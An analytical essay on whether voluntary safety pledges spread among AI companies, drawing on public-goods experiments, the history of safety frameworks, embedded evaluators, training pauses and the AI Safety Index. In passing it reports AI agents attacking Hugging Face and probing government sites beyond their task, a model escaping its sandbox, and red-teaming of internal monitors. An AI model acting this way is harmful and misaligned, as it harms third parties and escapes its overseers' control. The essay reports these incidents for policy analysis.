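Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025), in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, let groups vote on pledges that players were then free to break. The 371 participants in Singapore played in groups of three, and each chose how much to produce in every round, up to 40 units. Each unit earned 12 points, but a disaster could wipe out a player's earnings for the round. The chance of disaster was the group's total production divided by 100, then squared. The group did best if each member produced 19.2 units, which carried a 33 percent risk. Players who considered only their own earnings would produce 25.8 units each, which raised the risk to 60 percent.

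After three ordinary rounds, some groups began to make pledges. Players proposed ceilings on their own production for the next three rounds, the group approved or rejected them by majority vote, and each player then decided whether to join the agreement. Players who exceeded their ceiling faced no penalty, but the others could see that they had exceeded it.

The pledges did not lower average production, which was 23.6 units, compared with 23.5 in groups that made no pledges. Players joined 85 percent of the time, and about 90 percent of members' production choices stayed within their pledges. But the average pledged ceiling was 25.4, almost what a selfish player would have produced anyway, and only a third of the pledges were below the player's own earlier production. An outsider who checked only compliance would have judged the pledges a success.

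Fines for exceeding a pledge raised compliance further, to about 98 percent, but did not reduce production, since players could avoid them by pledging little or staying out. Peer evaluation didn't help either. Players in some groups awarded one another reputation points, and the experimenters had a tree planted in the winner's name. Where there were no fines, the share of ambitious pledges fell from 33 to 16 percent with peer evaluation, although the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

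In Magdeburg, by contrast, review had made pledges more ambitious. One possible reason is that review affected the common target the Magdeburg groups set, and the Singapore groups had no such target. Del Ponte and colleagues also surveyed earlier experiments on peer evaluation and found that its effects on contributions ranged from mildly positive to none and tended to fade.

A newer study, *Making and breaking promises* (Koch and Lange, 2026), looks at promises whose cost is unknown when people make them, which is the usual position of an AI company that pledges safeguards for a future model. It found that uncertainty about costs made pledges cautious. Peer review raised pledges but did not reliably raise contributions. When costs were uncertain at the time of the pledge, review increased contributions only in groups whose members were alike, not in groups that mixed high-cost and low-cost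 players. Reviewers mostly looked at how much a player gave and tended to ignore what it had cost.

### One commitment for everyone

In all these experiments the players chose their own pledges. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, tested whether negotiating a single commitment for everyone would work better. They recruited 500 people in Munich to play in groups of four. In the main experiments, group members differed in wealth and in how much they gained from the common project.

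Some groups made individual commitments, as countries do under the Paris Agreement. Others had to agree unanimously on a list that could assign a different amount to each member. In the remaining groups, each member proposed one minimum for all, and the lowest proposal applied to everyone taking part. Players could always stay out of the negotiation. The researchers ran each design both with commitments that the computer enforced and with commitments that players could ignore. The table gives averages for all players, as percentages of the amount that would have been best for the group:

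| What the group negotiated | Enforced: committed | Enforced: given | Not enforced: committed | Not enforced: given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual commitments | 40 | 45 | 65 | 34 |
| A different amount for each member | 33 | 48 | 25 | 34 |
| One minimum for all | 73 | 83 | 78 | 52 |

A common minimum works because it changes what a player gains by proposing more. In a game with four equal players, suppose every unit given pays 0.5 to each of them. A player who alone gives 10 more units gets back only 5, a loss of 5. But if the player with the lowest proposal raises it by 10, and the others have already proposed at least the new amount, all four give 10 more and each gets back 20. Proposing more also carries little risk, because nobody has to give more than the others.

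The groups that negotiated a different amount for each member mostly failed because they could not agree. Only 43 percent of their negotiations ended in a deal. When all four players were alike, an equal split was the obvious solution, and these groups did as well as those with a common minimum.

When individual commitments were not enforced, people promised more (65 percent rather than 40) but gave less (34 percent rather than 45). Announced commitments can therefore rise while conduct gets worse. People also broke promises under the common minimum, but groups that used it without enforcement still gave slightly more than groups with enforced individual commitments.

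Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt (2022), in *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*, got a similar result in a more realistic setting. Student delegates at six universities spent a day representing countries in simulated climate talks. Committees that negotiated a single carbon price achieved deeper emission cuts for 2050 and had more countries take part than committees in which countries set their own targets. The comparison wasn't entirely even, because the carbon price came with a border tax meant to stop emissions from moving to countries outside the agreement.

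The Seoul commitments of 2024 are closer to the individual design, because they left each company to write its own safety framework. A common minimum would also work differently from a race to the top, because the least willing company would set the level for everyone. Schmidt and Ockenfels suggest that climate negotiators could avoid this problem by starting with a smaller club of willing countries and using rewards and penalties to bring in the rest.

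### From students to AI companies

These games have well-known weaknesses even as models of climate policy. Martin, Timmons and Lunn (2026), in *How well do economic games model collective climate action?*, reviewed 165 sources and found that 92 of the studies used only students. Most of the games had people cooperate by putting money into a common pot, whereas much climate action, like a pledge to pause, means giving up something profitable.

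AI companies also differ from students in that their executives answer to boards and investors, who may press them to keep a promise or to abandon it. A Magdeburg student who gave up every red chip lost €15, while a long pause could cost a leading AI company billions of dollars, which gives companies a much stronger reason to break expensive pledges. On the other hand, the students' grades had no effect on their earnings, whereas a company with a bad reputation may lose recruits and customers, so the experiments may understate the effect of peer review.

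The Magdeburg players all had the same chips and faced the same losses, whereas AI companies differ in wealth, technical lead and how much they would lose from a month's delay. Koch and Lange's results suggest that review works less well in groups whose members differ, and that reviewers may give a company little credit for a measure that is unusually expensive for it.

AI companies are in some ways a more promising case than countries. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so their number is much closer to a laboratory group of five than to the nearly 200 parties to the Paris Agreement. Barrett and Dannenberg note that the temptation to free-ride generally grows with group size. Company leaders can also talk to one another at length. Del Ponte and colleagues cite evidence that open conversation improves cooperation, while several experiments found that announcing intentions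 alone did not.

The laboratory players also knew exactly how many chips would remove the danger they faced. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* suggests that groups may need to know where a catastrophic threshold lies to within roughly 10 to 30 percent before they act together. Nobody can locate a dangerous level of AI capability that precisely.

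Small changes in a game can also alter its results. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) compared many versions of the public goods game in which players could punish one another. The effect of punishment depended on the length of the game, how the choice to contribute was presented, and whether players could see one another's results. Exact figures such as the 19 percent rise in Magdeburg are therefore a poor guide to how AI companies would behave. The gap between promises and contributions is a more reliable guide because it appeared in several different games.

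Perhaps the most important difference is that every player in these experiments could see exactly what the others had given. Barrett and Dannenberg acknowledge that they tested review under perfect information, and that real countries had stated their climate pledges in terms that were hard to compare. AI companies' frameworks also differ in their terms, and outsiders often have to rely on a company's own account of its tests and safeguards. The Magdeburg players who graded midway or at the end would have had only the pledges to grade if they had not seen what others gave.

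## When AI companies have copied one another's commitments

In the experiments, players saw one another's pledges on a screen. According to Amodei, AI companies learn which of their rivals' practices matter partly from candidates who turn them down. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they rejected. Once a few candidates have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei compares this process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to coordinate it, and he thinks people underestimate it.

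The strength of this pressure depends on how much a rival loses by not adopting the safety practice. Suppose, with invented figures, that the rival loses ten researchers a year because it lacks the practice, and that each would have been worth $5 million to it. The rival gains by adopting the practice if doing so costs less than $50 million a year. Inviting outside testers might well cost less than that, but holding back a leading model might not. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, six weeks of sales come to about $7.8 billion, so a delay that lost the company just 1 percent of those sales would cost it $78 million. If recruits can't see inside either company, the rival could also spend less by adopting the practice in name and doing less of what it involves.

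### What rivals learn from recruits

Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but points out that people who want a job at Anthropic have to show that they fit its culture, so they may praise X without meaning it. Rivals who hear about this praise may overestimate how much X matters to the people they want to hire. He still thinks the effects are usually good. A rival could test how much X matters to candidates by adopting X and seeing whether it loses fewer of them. Outsiders can't check the results of such a test because Amodei's account names neither the practices nor the companies that took an interest in them.

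A more serious objection is that the company setting the example also speeds up the race. Amodei admits that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards but also accelerates the field by being ahead. A rival might respond to Anthropic by adding a month of testing to each model but also releasing its models three months sooner to keep up. Mowshowitz considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks even Anthropic's safety practices are badly inadequate. Amodei also concedes that the mechanism works to some extent for a company that isn't in front, so Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic could set an example from second place. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for everyone to slow down.

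Neither objection shows that companies don't copy one another. To find out whether they do, we have to look at particular commitments and their dates.

### The spread of safety frameworks

Anthropic's favourite example is its own Responsible Scaling Policy. The company says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its announcement. Amodei went further in early 2025, saying in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that the other companies had "all followed suit" within months. He added that Anthropic sometimes follows them.

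Obsolete, which has been critical of Anthropic, agrees that its policy came first and that others followed. But the dates fit "within a few months" only in part:

| First version published | Company | Time after Anthropic's (September 19, 2023) | Nearest government request |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 18, 2023 | OpenAI | 3 months | Britain's request before the Bletchley summit of November 2023 |
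| May 17, 2024 | Google DeepMind | 8 months | Seoul summit, four days later |
| February 2025 | Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, G42 | 17 months | Deadline set at Seoul |

The last column shows the difficulty with Anthropic's claim. Before hosting the Bletchley summit, the British government asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies in nine areas, including one it called "responsible capability scaling". In its October 2023 answer, OpenAI described a policy of this kind that it was still preparing. The Seoul commitments of May 2024 then made the Paris summit the deadline for publishing such policies.

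The February 2025 group looks like a response to that deadline. For almost a year and a half, recruits could have told Meta or Amazon that they preferred a company with a safety framework, yet neither company published one until the summit was imminent. Wildeford, writing from Paris that week, also found Google DeepMind updating its framework and OpenAI reporting progress on its commitments. Competition for staff would probably have produced more scattered dates. Not every signatory met the deadline, though, since METR counted only twelve companies with frameworks in December 2025, fewer than had signed at Seoul.

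The first version of OpenAI's framework is the most likely case of imitation, because it came soon after Anthropic's and well before anyone had set a deadline. But OpenAI also had a government request to answer, and METR, which introduced the idea, could have promoted it to other companies without Anthropic's help. Google DeepMind's framework is harder to classify. It came eight months after Anthropic's, which is a long delay if it was copied, and four days before an international summit, which may explain the timing.

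Both explanations can be true. A government can more easily get companies to write safety frameworks if one company has already written one. Anthropic's announcement may therefore have influenced Meta and Amazon through officials in London and Seoul. That influence would not be the market-like pressure that Amodei describes, and it would depend on governments staying interested.

Companies mainly copied the format of one another's frameworks. A third of the companies in METR's count had left out any condition for halting development, which is the most demanding promise a framework can contain.

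### Embedded evaluators: the promise

In September 2026, one company matched another's announcement in less than a day. On September 12, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company was following its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei said Anthropic was committing to this whatever other companies did.

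Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a "great idea" the same day and said OpenAI would follow suit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support for the essay. In the account of their reactions in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, only Altman added a promise about evaluators.

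OpenAI had its own reasons to promise something. That summer, a swarm of its AI agents had attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, and other targets unrelated to their task. Employees across the industry were worried. In July, 1,224 people at frontier companies asked the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI development, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The day before Amodei's essay, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had discussed a voluntary pause, coordinated with rivals, at a staff meeting. Altman said that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

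These pressures explain why OpenAI would want to announce a safety measure in September, but not why it chose the one Anthropic had announced a few hours earlier. No law or deadline required that measure, since the White House accord on outside audits came more than two weeks later. Altman's promise is therefore the clearest evidence so far that one AI company's pledge can prompt another company to make one.

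The pledge was somewhat easier for Anthropic to make than it looked, because it extended an existing relationship with METR. METR had been reviewing the company's risk reports for months, and in March one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems to find their weaknesses.

### Embedded evaluators: the terms

The details took longer to negotiate. In the week of October 12, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. It announced its terms on October 15. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

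OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16. Apollo Research is to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Transluce is to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire is to analyse what happens inside models during training. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* gives the fullest comparison of these agreements with Altman's promise, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds details of Apollo's access.

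| | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms for its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Short pilots, such as four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Questions agreed in advance with each assessor |
| Conversations with staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo may speak to employees whom OpenAI has approved |
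| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Internal Slack messages, and material OpenAI withholds on grounds of security, intellectual property or feasibility |
| Veto over publication | None | No right to suppress a finding for being unfavourable, but Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, and Apollo may explain how this limits its report |

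OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. METR had tried to prevent this sort of problem in October by proposing that developers allow timely publication and private interviews with staff.

The rule on conversations is an important limit on what Apollo can publish. For example, if an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system failed for a week, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches the assessors, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This would probably deter most engineers from reporting embarrassing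 failures.

The access Anthropic gives evaluators has limits too. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company withholds its model architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it. Only METR has this level of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that reviews Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, has a narrow task and needs the company's approval to publish. Mowshowitz thinks neither company has fully delivered employee-like access.

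But the gap between the companies is large, and it is widest on the job for which Amodei originally proposed evaluators. METR can report on Anthropic's practices, while Mowshowitz points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed regard the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls that outside auditors negotiated with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and that no colleague had a good answer when Balesni asked why anyone needed to negotiate after what Altman had said in public.

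OpenAI adopted the same label in September, but by mid-November it had matched only part of the commitment level. This resembles the partial matching by conditional cooperators in laboratory experiments. It could still change. OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships, and it has agreed with Transluce to aim for a second, broader study in early 2027. Anthropic's terms also improved under negotiation. No law required OpenAI to admit any groups, yet its programme covers four, some of which have access to unreleased models and training data.

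Government influence is again a rival explanation, this time for the version of the commitment that OpenAI delivered. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI linking the assessments to the White House accord, in which it had agreed to have its safety controls independently assessed. According to Mowshowitz, the company didn't mention Altman's earlier, much stronger promise. Altman may have followed Anthropic's example when he made his announcement, and OpenAI may then have tried to meet the accord's standard instead.

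### A postponed training run

Anthropic's next unilateral commitment was more expensive. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a language model, when the model learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. Anthropic wanted to make its models harder to steal and better aligned before it began. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

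Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The effect on the field as a whole is probably smaller, because some research continues during the pause. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic has continued its smaller-scale experiments, which will recover some of the lost time, and rivals are free to continue all their work.

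The delay would therefore do more good if others joined in. OpenAI replied within hours but did not announce a delay of its own. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, with shared standards that companies would have to meet before passing each threshold. They also made a real concession, though not on delay, by publishing data on how the perplexity of OpenAI's models had changed over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure means a better model, and competitors can learn something about OpenAI's progress from the data.

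As of December 5, no other rival appears to have postponed a training run in response either. Five days is a short time to change a training schedule, though companies can announce an intention much faster, as Altman did in September.

OpenAI could reply that it had acted first. In August, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment used for testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that the company's Astra model might reach the highest cyberattack threshold in its safety framework. OpenAI paused training again in late September after its agents behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI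 pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). The November 30 statement mentions this second pause and describes the resulting competitive disadvantage as real.

So OpenAI may have seen nothing to match. Anthropic may even have been following OpenAI. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* found that Anthropic's stock market prospectus, filed on October 26, already disclosed a recent decision to delay a training run by more than a month, so Anthropic had decided no later than a month after OpenAI's second pause. Amodei says that no incident at Anthropic prompted the decision, but in September he had urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. Incidents explain the timing of OpenAI's two pauses better than any rival's pledge does, and one of those incidents may help explain Anthropic's delay too.

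OpenAI's statement also reads like that of a conditional cooperator. The company complains that it increasingly has to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and it wants shared standards so that the more careful ones don't fall behind. Although Amodei is the best-known advocate of the race to the top, he doesn't expect voluntary imitation to be enough here. UA.News quotes him as writing that only a law can ensure widespread compliance.

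### Whether cheap pledges spread faster

A rival matched the promise of embedded evaluators within a day, but no company seems to have matched the training delay within five days. This is consistent with companies copying easy pledges faster than demanding ones, but the two cases differ in too many other ways to establish that. Amodei had asked every company to adopt evaluators, but he presented the delay as Anthropic's own decision and asked for legislation. OpenAI also had no embedded evaluators in September, but by November it had already paused training twice.

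The cost of either pledge is also hard to estimate. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released new models on November 9 as usual despite the six-week pretraining delay, and that its shares rose about 7 percent on the day of the announcement. The rise is weak evidence about the delay's cost, because an index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. Evaluators seem cheap, but a leak by one of them could expose a training method worth billions of dollars. Anyone who ranks the pledges by cost after seeing which one spread may call a pledge cheap because rivals copied it.

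The terms of OpenAI's evaluator programme are better evidence, because they let us compare parts of one company's pledge. OpenAI was willing to name respected assessors, give them access to selected models and data, and let them publish reports. It withheld unsupervised conversations with staff, internal messages, and a check on whether it keeps its own commitments, which are the parts that would expose it most. Safety frameworks spread in a similar way, with more companies adopting the format than the promise to halt development.

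No other company copied an earlier delay by Anthropic. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for about six months because it was unsure of the model's safety and didn't want to start a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and the race started anyway. But Anthropic hadn't announced the delay, so its rivals had no pledge to copy.

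## What published safety rankings do to the companies they rank

A company can copy a rival's commitment only if it knows about it, and it has more reason to copy it if recruits, customers and reporters can see which companies are behind. Safety rankings are meant to make those differences visible. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, publishes the best-known ranking. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) states the aim of creating "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

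A ranking compares practices that companies describe across dozens of separate documents. It embarrasses the lowest-ranked company, gives the highest-ranked one something to show recruits, and can show each company what to fix. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, graded companies for the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024) and said in it that such evaluations can encourage competitors to act more responsibly.

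A company that learns it is well above the average may decide it is doing more than it needs to. Suppose four companies spend 80, 40, 40 and 40 hours testing each model, an average of 50. If a ranking leads each to move a fifth of the way towards the average, they will spend 74, 42, 42 and 42 hours. The companies are then more alike, but the average is still 50 and the most careful company tests less than before.

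Companies may also improve what the ranking measures and neglect the rest. The institute can't grade how well companies protect their models' weights from theft, because companies rarely disclose it. A company would therefore raise its grade more by assigning an employee to write public documents than to guard the weights.

### Electricity bills and restaurant windows

Schultz, Nolan and colleagues tested the effects of comparison on households for *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (2007). They left messages at 290 homes in San Marcos, California, telling each household how much electricity it had used and how much its neighbours used on average. Households above the average cut their use by 1.22 kilowatt-hours a day, while those below it increased theirs by 0.89.

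Some of that drift would have happened anyway, since a household that uses unusually little one week tends to use more the next. But the researchers also randomly chose some households to receive a drawn face with the same figures, smiling for those below the average and frowning for those above it. The low users who got a smile did not significantly increase their consumption. The sign of approval seems to have stopped them from treating the average as a target.

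Larger trials support this. In *Social Norms and Energy Conservation* (2011), Allcott analysed experiments covering about 600,000 American households, some of which received regular reports comparing them with their neighbours. The reports, which also praised low users, cut electricity use by 2 percent on average compared with the control groups. The heaviest tenth of users cut theirs by 6.3 percent and the lightest tenth by 0.3 percent, so the low users did not start using more.

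Restaurants are closer to AI companies because they compete for customers. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced window cards showing each restaurant's hygiene grade. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 percent relative to the rest of California. This became a standard example of disclosure that works. But *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) traced the apparent benefit to a salmonella outbreak in southern California that had distorted the comparison, and found no evidence that the cards reduced illness. Inspection scores had still risen, but this may have been because kitchens were cleaner or because inspectors graded more generously.

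### How the AI Safety Index works

The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety means preparing for AI that could match or exceed human abilities and escape control.

Staff at the Future of Life Institute collected public evidence up to June 3, 2026, and sent each company a 35-question survey on topics such as whistleblowing and outside testing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, using their own judgment to weight the indicators. The institute converted the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores.

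The reviewers grade each company against absolute standards. Anthropic ranked first but received only a C+ and a list of faults, so it had less reason to relax than a household that is told only that it does better than its neighbours.

Because the domains count equally, a company can raise its overall score with fairly little effort by disclosing more. Going from a D to a B in information sharing adds 2 points in that domain and a third of a point overall, which in July 2026 would have lifted Z.ai almost to Meta's level. One of the domain's ten indicators is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which the institute also supports, so the Index to a small extent measures agreement with its publisher.

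The institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify what companies report and has to assume that their official statements are true.

### Four editions of grades

The table combines the summer 2026 scores with those in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025 Edition* (2025). Ranks are in brackets. Z.ai was called Zhipu AI in the first two editions.

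| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (1) | 2.64 (1) | 2.67 (1) | 2.66 (1) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (3) | 2.10 (2) | 2.31 (2) | 2.28 (2) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (2) | 1.76 (3) | 2.08 (3) | 2.01 (3) |
| Meta | 0.65 (6) | 1.06 (5) | 1.10 (6) | 1.32 (4) |
| Z.ai | 1.11 (4) | 0.62 (6) | 1.12 (5) | 0.88 (5) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 (8) | 0.87 (6) |
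| xAI | 0.75 (5) | 1.23 (4) | 1.17 (4) | 0.65 (7) |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 (7) | 1.02 (7) | 0.47 (8) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 (9) |
| *Indicators* | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| *Reviewers* | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Meta's rise from sixth to fourth is weak evidence that the ranking pushed it to improve, because it rose mostly as other companies' scores fell. In December 2025, only 0.07 points separated fourth place from sixth. Meta would still have come fourth in July 2026 with its old score of 1.10, because xAI and Z.ai both dropped below that.

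Meta gained 0.22 points, with better grades in four domains and a worse one for current harms. About 0.1 of the gain came from information sharing, where its grade rose from D- to D+. Meta had not answered the survey for the December edition but answered it in 2026. xAI answered for December but not in 2026, and its information sharing grade fell from C to D. But xAI also lost marks for governance, its safety framework and its risk assessment, where one reviewer found "gaping holes". It lost half a point overall and fell from fourth to seventh, so its fall is better evidence of a real change than Meta's rise.

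Between July 2025 and July 2026, the average score for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rose from 2.17 to 2.32, so the scores don't show leaders drifting down towards the average. The average for Meta, xAI and Z.ai fell slightly, from 0.97 to 0.95. As a group, the weaker companies did not improve after a year of poor grades.

The leader, Anthropic, did fall back on one demanding practice, though. In July 2025 the reviewers praised it for running the only biological-risk trials with human participants, which test whether a model helps people do something dangerous. A year later, the institute found that no company had run such a trial on the flagship model the institute assessed. Anthropic may have stopped for reasons unrelated to the ranking, such as cost or the pace of new releases.

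### Whether the scores are comparable

The first two editions are hard to compare because the institute cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33 and reorganised the openness domain between them. Anthropic's grade for openness rose from D+ in December 2024 to A- seven months later, which accounts for about 0.4 of its 0.51-point overall gain. OpenAI's rose from D- to B. A change in marking explains such large increases more easily than a sudden change in conduct.

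The last two editions share 35 indicators, and seven of the eight companies graded in both lost points in the later one. The two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, don't seem to explain the losses. Both are in the current harms domain, where grades rose for four companies and fell for two. The largest losses came in risk assessment, where the six indicators stayed the same and six of the eight companies got worse grades.

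The panel also changed, with two reviewers leaving and one joining, though four people have served on every panel. If five reviewers grade each domain and one is replaced by someone who grades every company a full letter lower, every overall score falls by 0.2. That is more than any of the top three companies lost between the last two editions. OpenAI, one of the three, lost only 0.03 points, which moved it from C+ to C in the published table. A stricter reviewer would not easily explain why Meta gained while xAI lost half a point. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't separate the effect of the panel from that of the companies' conduct.

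A second ranking has had similar trouble. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores how much AI developers disclose, out of 100. According to its *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score was 41 in 2025, down from 58 in 2024 but up from 37 in 2023. The researchers used the same indicators in 2023 and 2024 but changed them for 2025.

The early rise is consistent with companies learning what the ranking rewarded. Direct contact may also have helped. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes how the researchers ask companies to clarify their practices and improve their disclosures as part of the scoring. The later fall suggests that some of the progress did not carry over to new questions, but the 2025 edition also added four companies that scored between 14 and 32, which pulled the average down.

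### What companies did with the advice

Since July 2025, the Future of Life Institute has told each company how to improve its grade. These recommendations allow a more direct test of the rankings' influence on companies than the scores do.

| Advice | First given | What had happened by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI: publish a full whistleblowing policy | July 2025 | Anthropic had published a partial policy, the others none |
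| xAI: strengthen its draft safety framework | July 2025 | xAI had published a finished version, which reviewers graded D |
| Z.ai: publish the framework it promised at Seoul | July 2025 | Z.ai had not published one |
| Meta: complete the survey | December 2025 | Meta had completed it |
| Anthropic, OpenAI: make danger thresholds measurable | December 2025 | The institute repeated the advice |
| OpenAI: lobby less against state safety laws | December 2025 | Reviewers still criticised its stance on such laws |

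Companies mostly followed the advice that asked for a document or a reply. Anthropic's publication of its whistleblowing policy is the best candidate for a change the Index helped cause. In December 2025, five months after the first recommendation, the institute noted that Anthropic had shared details of the policy and promised to publish it soon. Anthropic published it that month. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) notes that the document covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and leaves other misconduct to unpublished policies.

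AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, may also deserve some credit. It began campaigning for companies to publish their policies in July 2025, the same month as the recommendation, and *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* used the Index's findings to support that demand. In September, California passed a law protecting AI whistleblowers. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one unnamed company answered AIWI's campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, so outside pressure can also make a company more resistant.

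The institute has sometimes implied that it had more influence than the dates support. In July 2025, Hardin (2025) wrote in *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* that OpenAI had moved up since the first edition partly by posting its whistleblowing policy and sharing information for the Index. But OpenAI had published that policy in October 2024, two months before the first edition, after a scandal over its restrictive agreements with departing staff. It released a revised version on January 12, 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), less than four weeks after AIWI reported on Anthropic's policy. The revision may have been a response to Anthropic, though OpenAI did not give that as a reason.

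Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, says the survey is already affecting discussions inside companies, though outsiders can't check this. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, he pointed out that more than half the companies had taken part, compared with little or no interest at first. Five of nine companies replied in 2026, but five of eight had replied in the previous edition.

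The Index seems even less effective at preventing backsliding, because a company can drop its most demanding promise and still get a better grade for the safety framework that contained it. In July 2026 the reviewers criticised Anthropic and three rivals for weakening their pause pledges, yet they raised Anthropic's grade for its safety framework from C+ to B-. They credited Anthropic for detailed definitions and outside reviews of its risk reports.

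### Mistral's objection

Mistral, a French company, came last in its first appearance in the Index. It told Axios that the Index penalises open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Businesses that use such a model decide how to adapt it and which safety controls to add. Mistral also argued that it is risky for a handful of companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone, and that independent scrutiny of open models checks their power. Axios printed no reply from the institute.

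The objection is partly valid. One indicator measures whether a developer stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which it can't control once it has released the weights. But an open-weight company can publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and Mistral had neither. Alibaba also releases open-weight models and scored 0.87, more than twice Mistral's 0.33.

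Chinese companies could also object that the Index rewards some practices, such as voluntary public policies, that are less common in China, where companies rely more on government rules. The institute accepts this and gives reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation, but lets them decide how much allowance to make.

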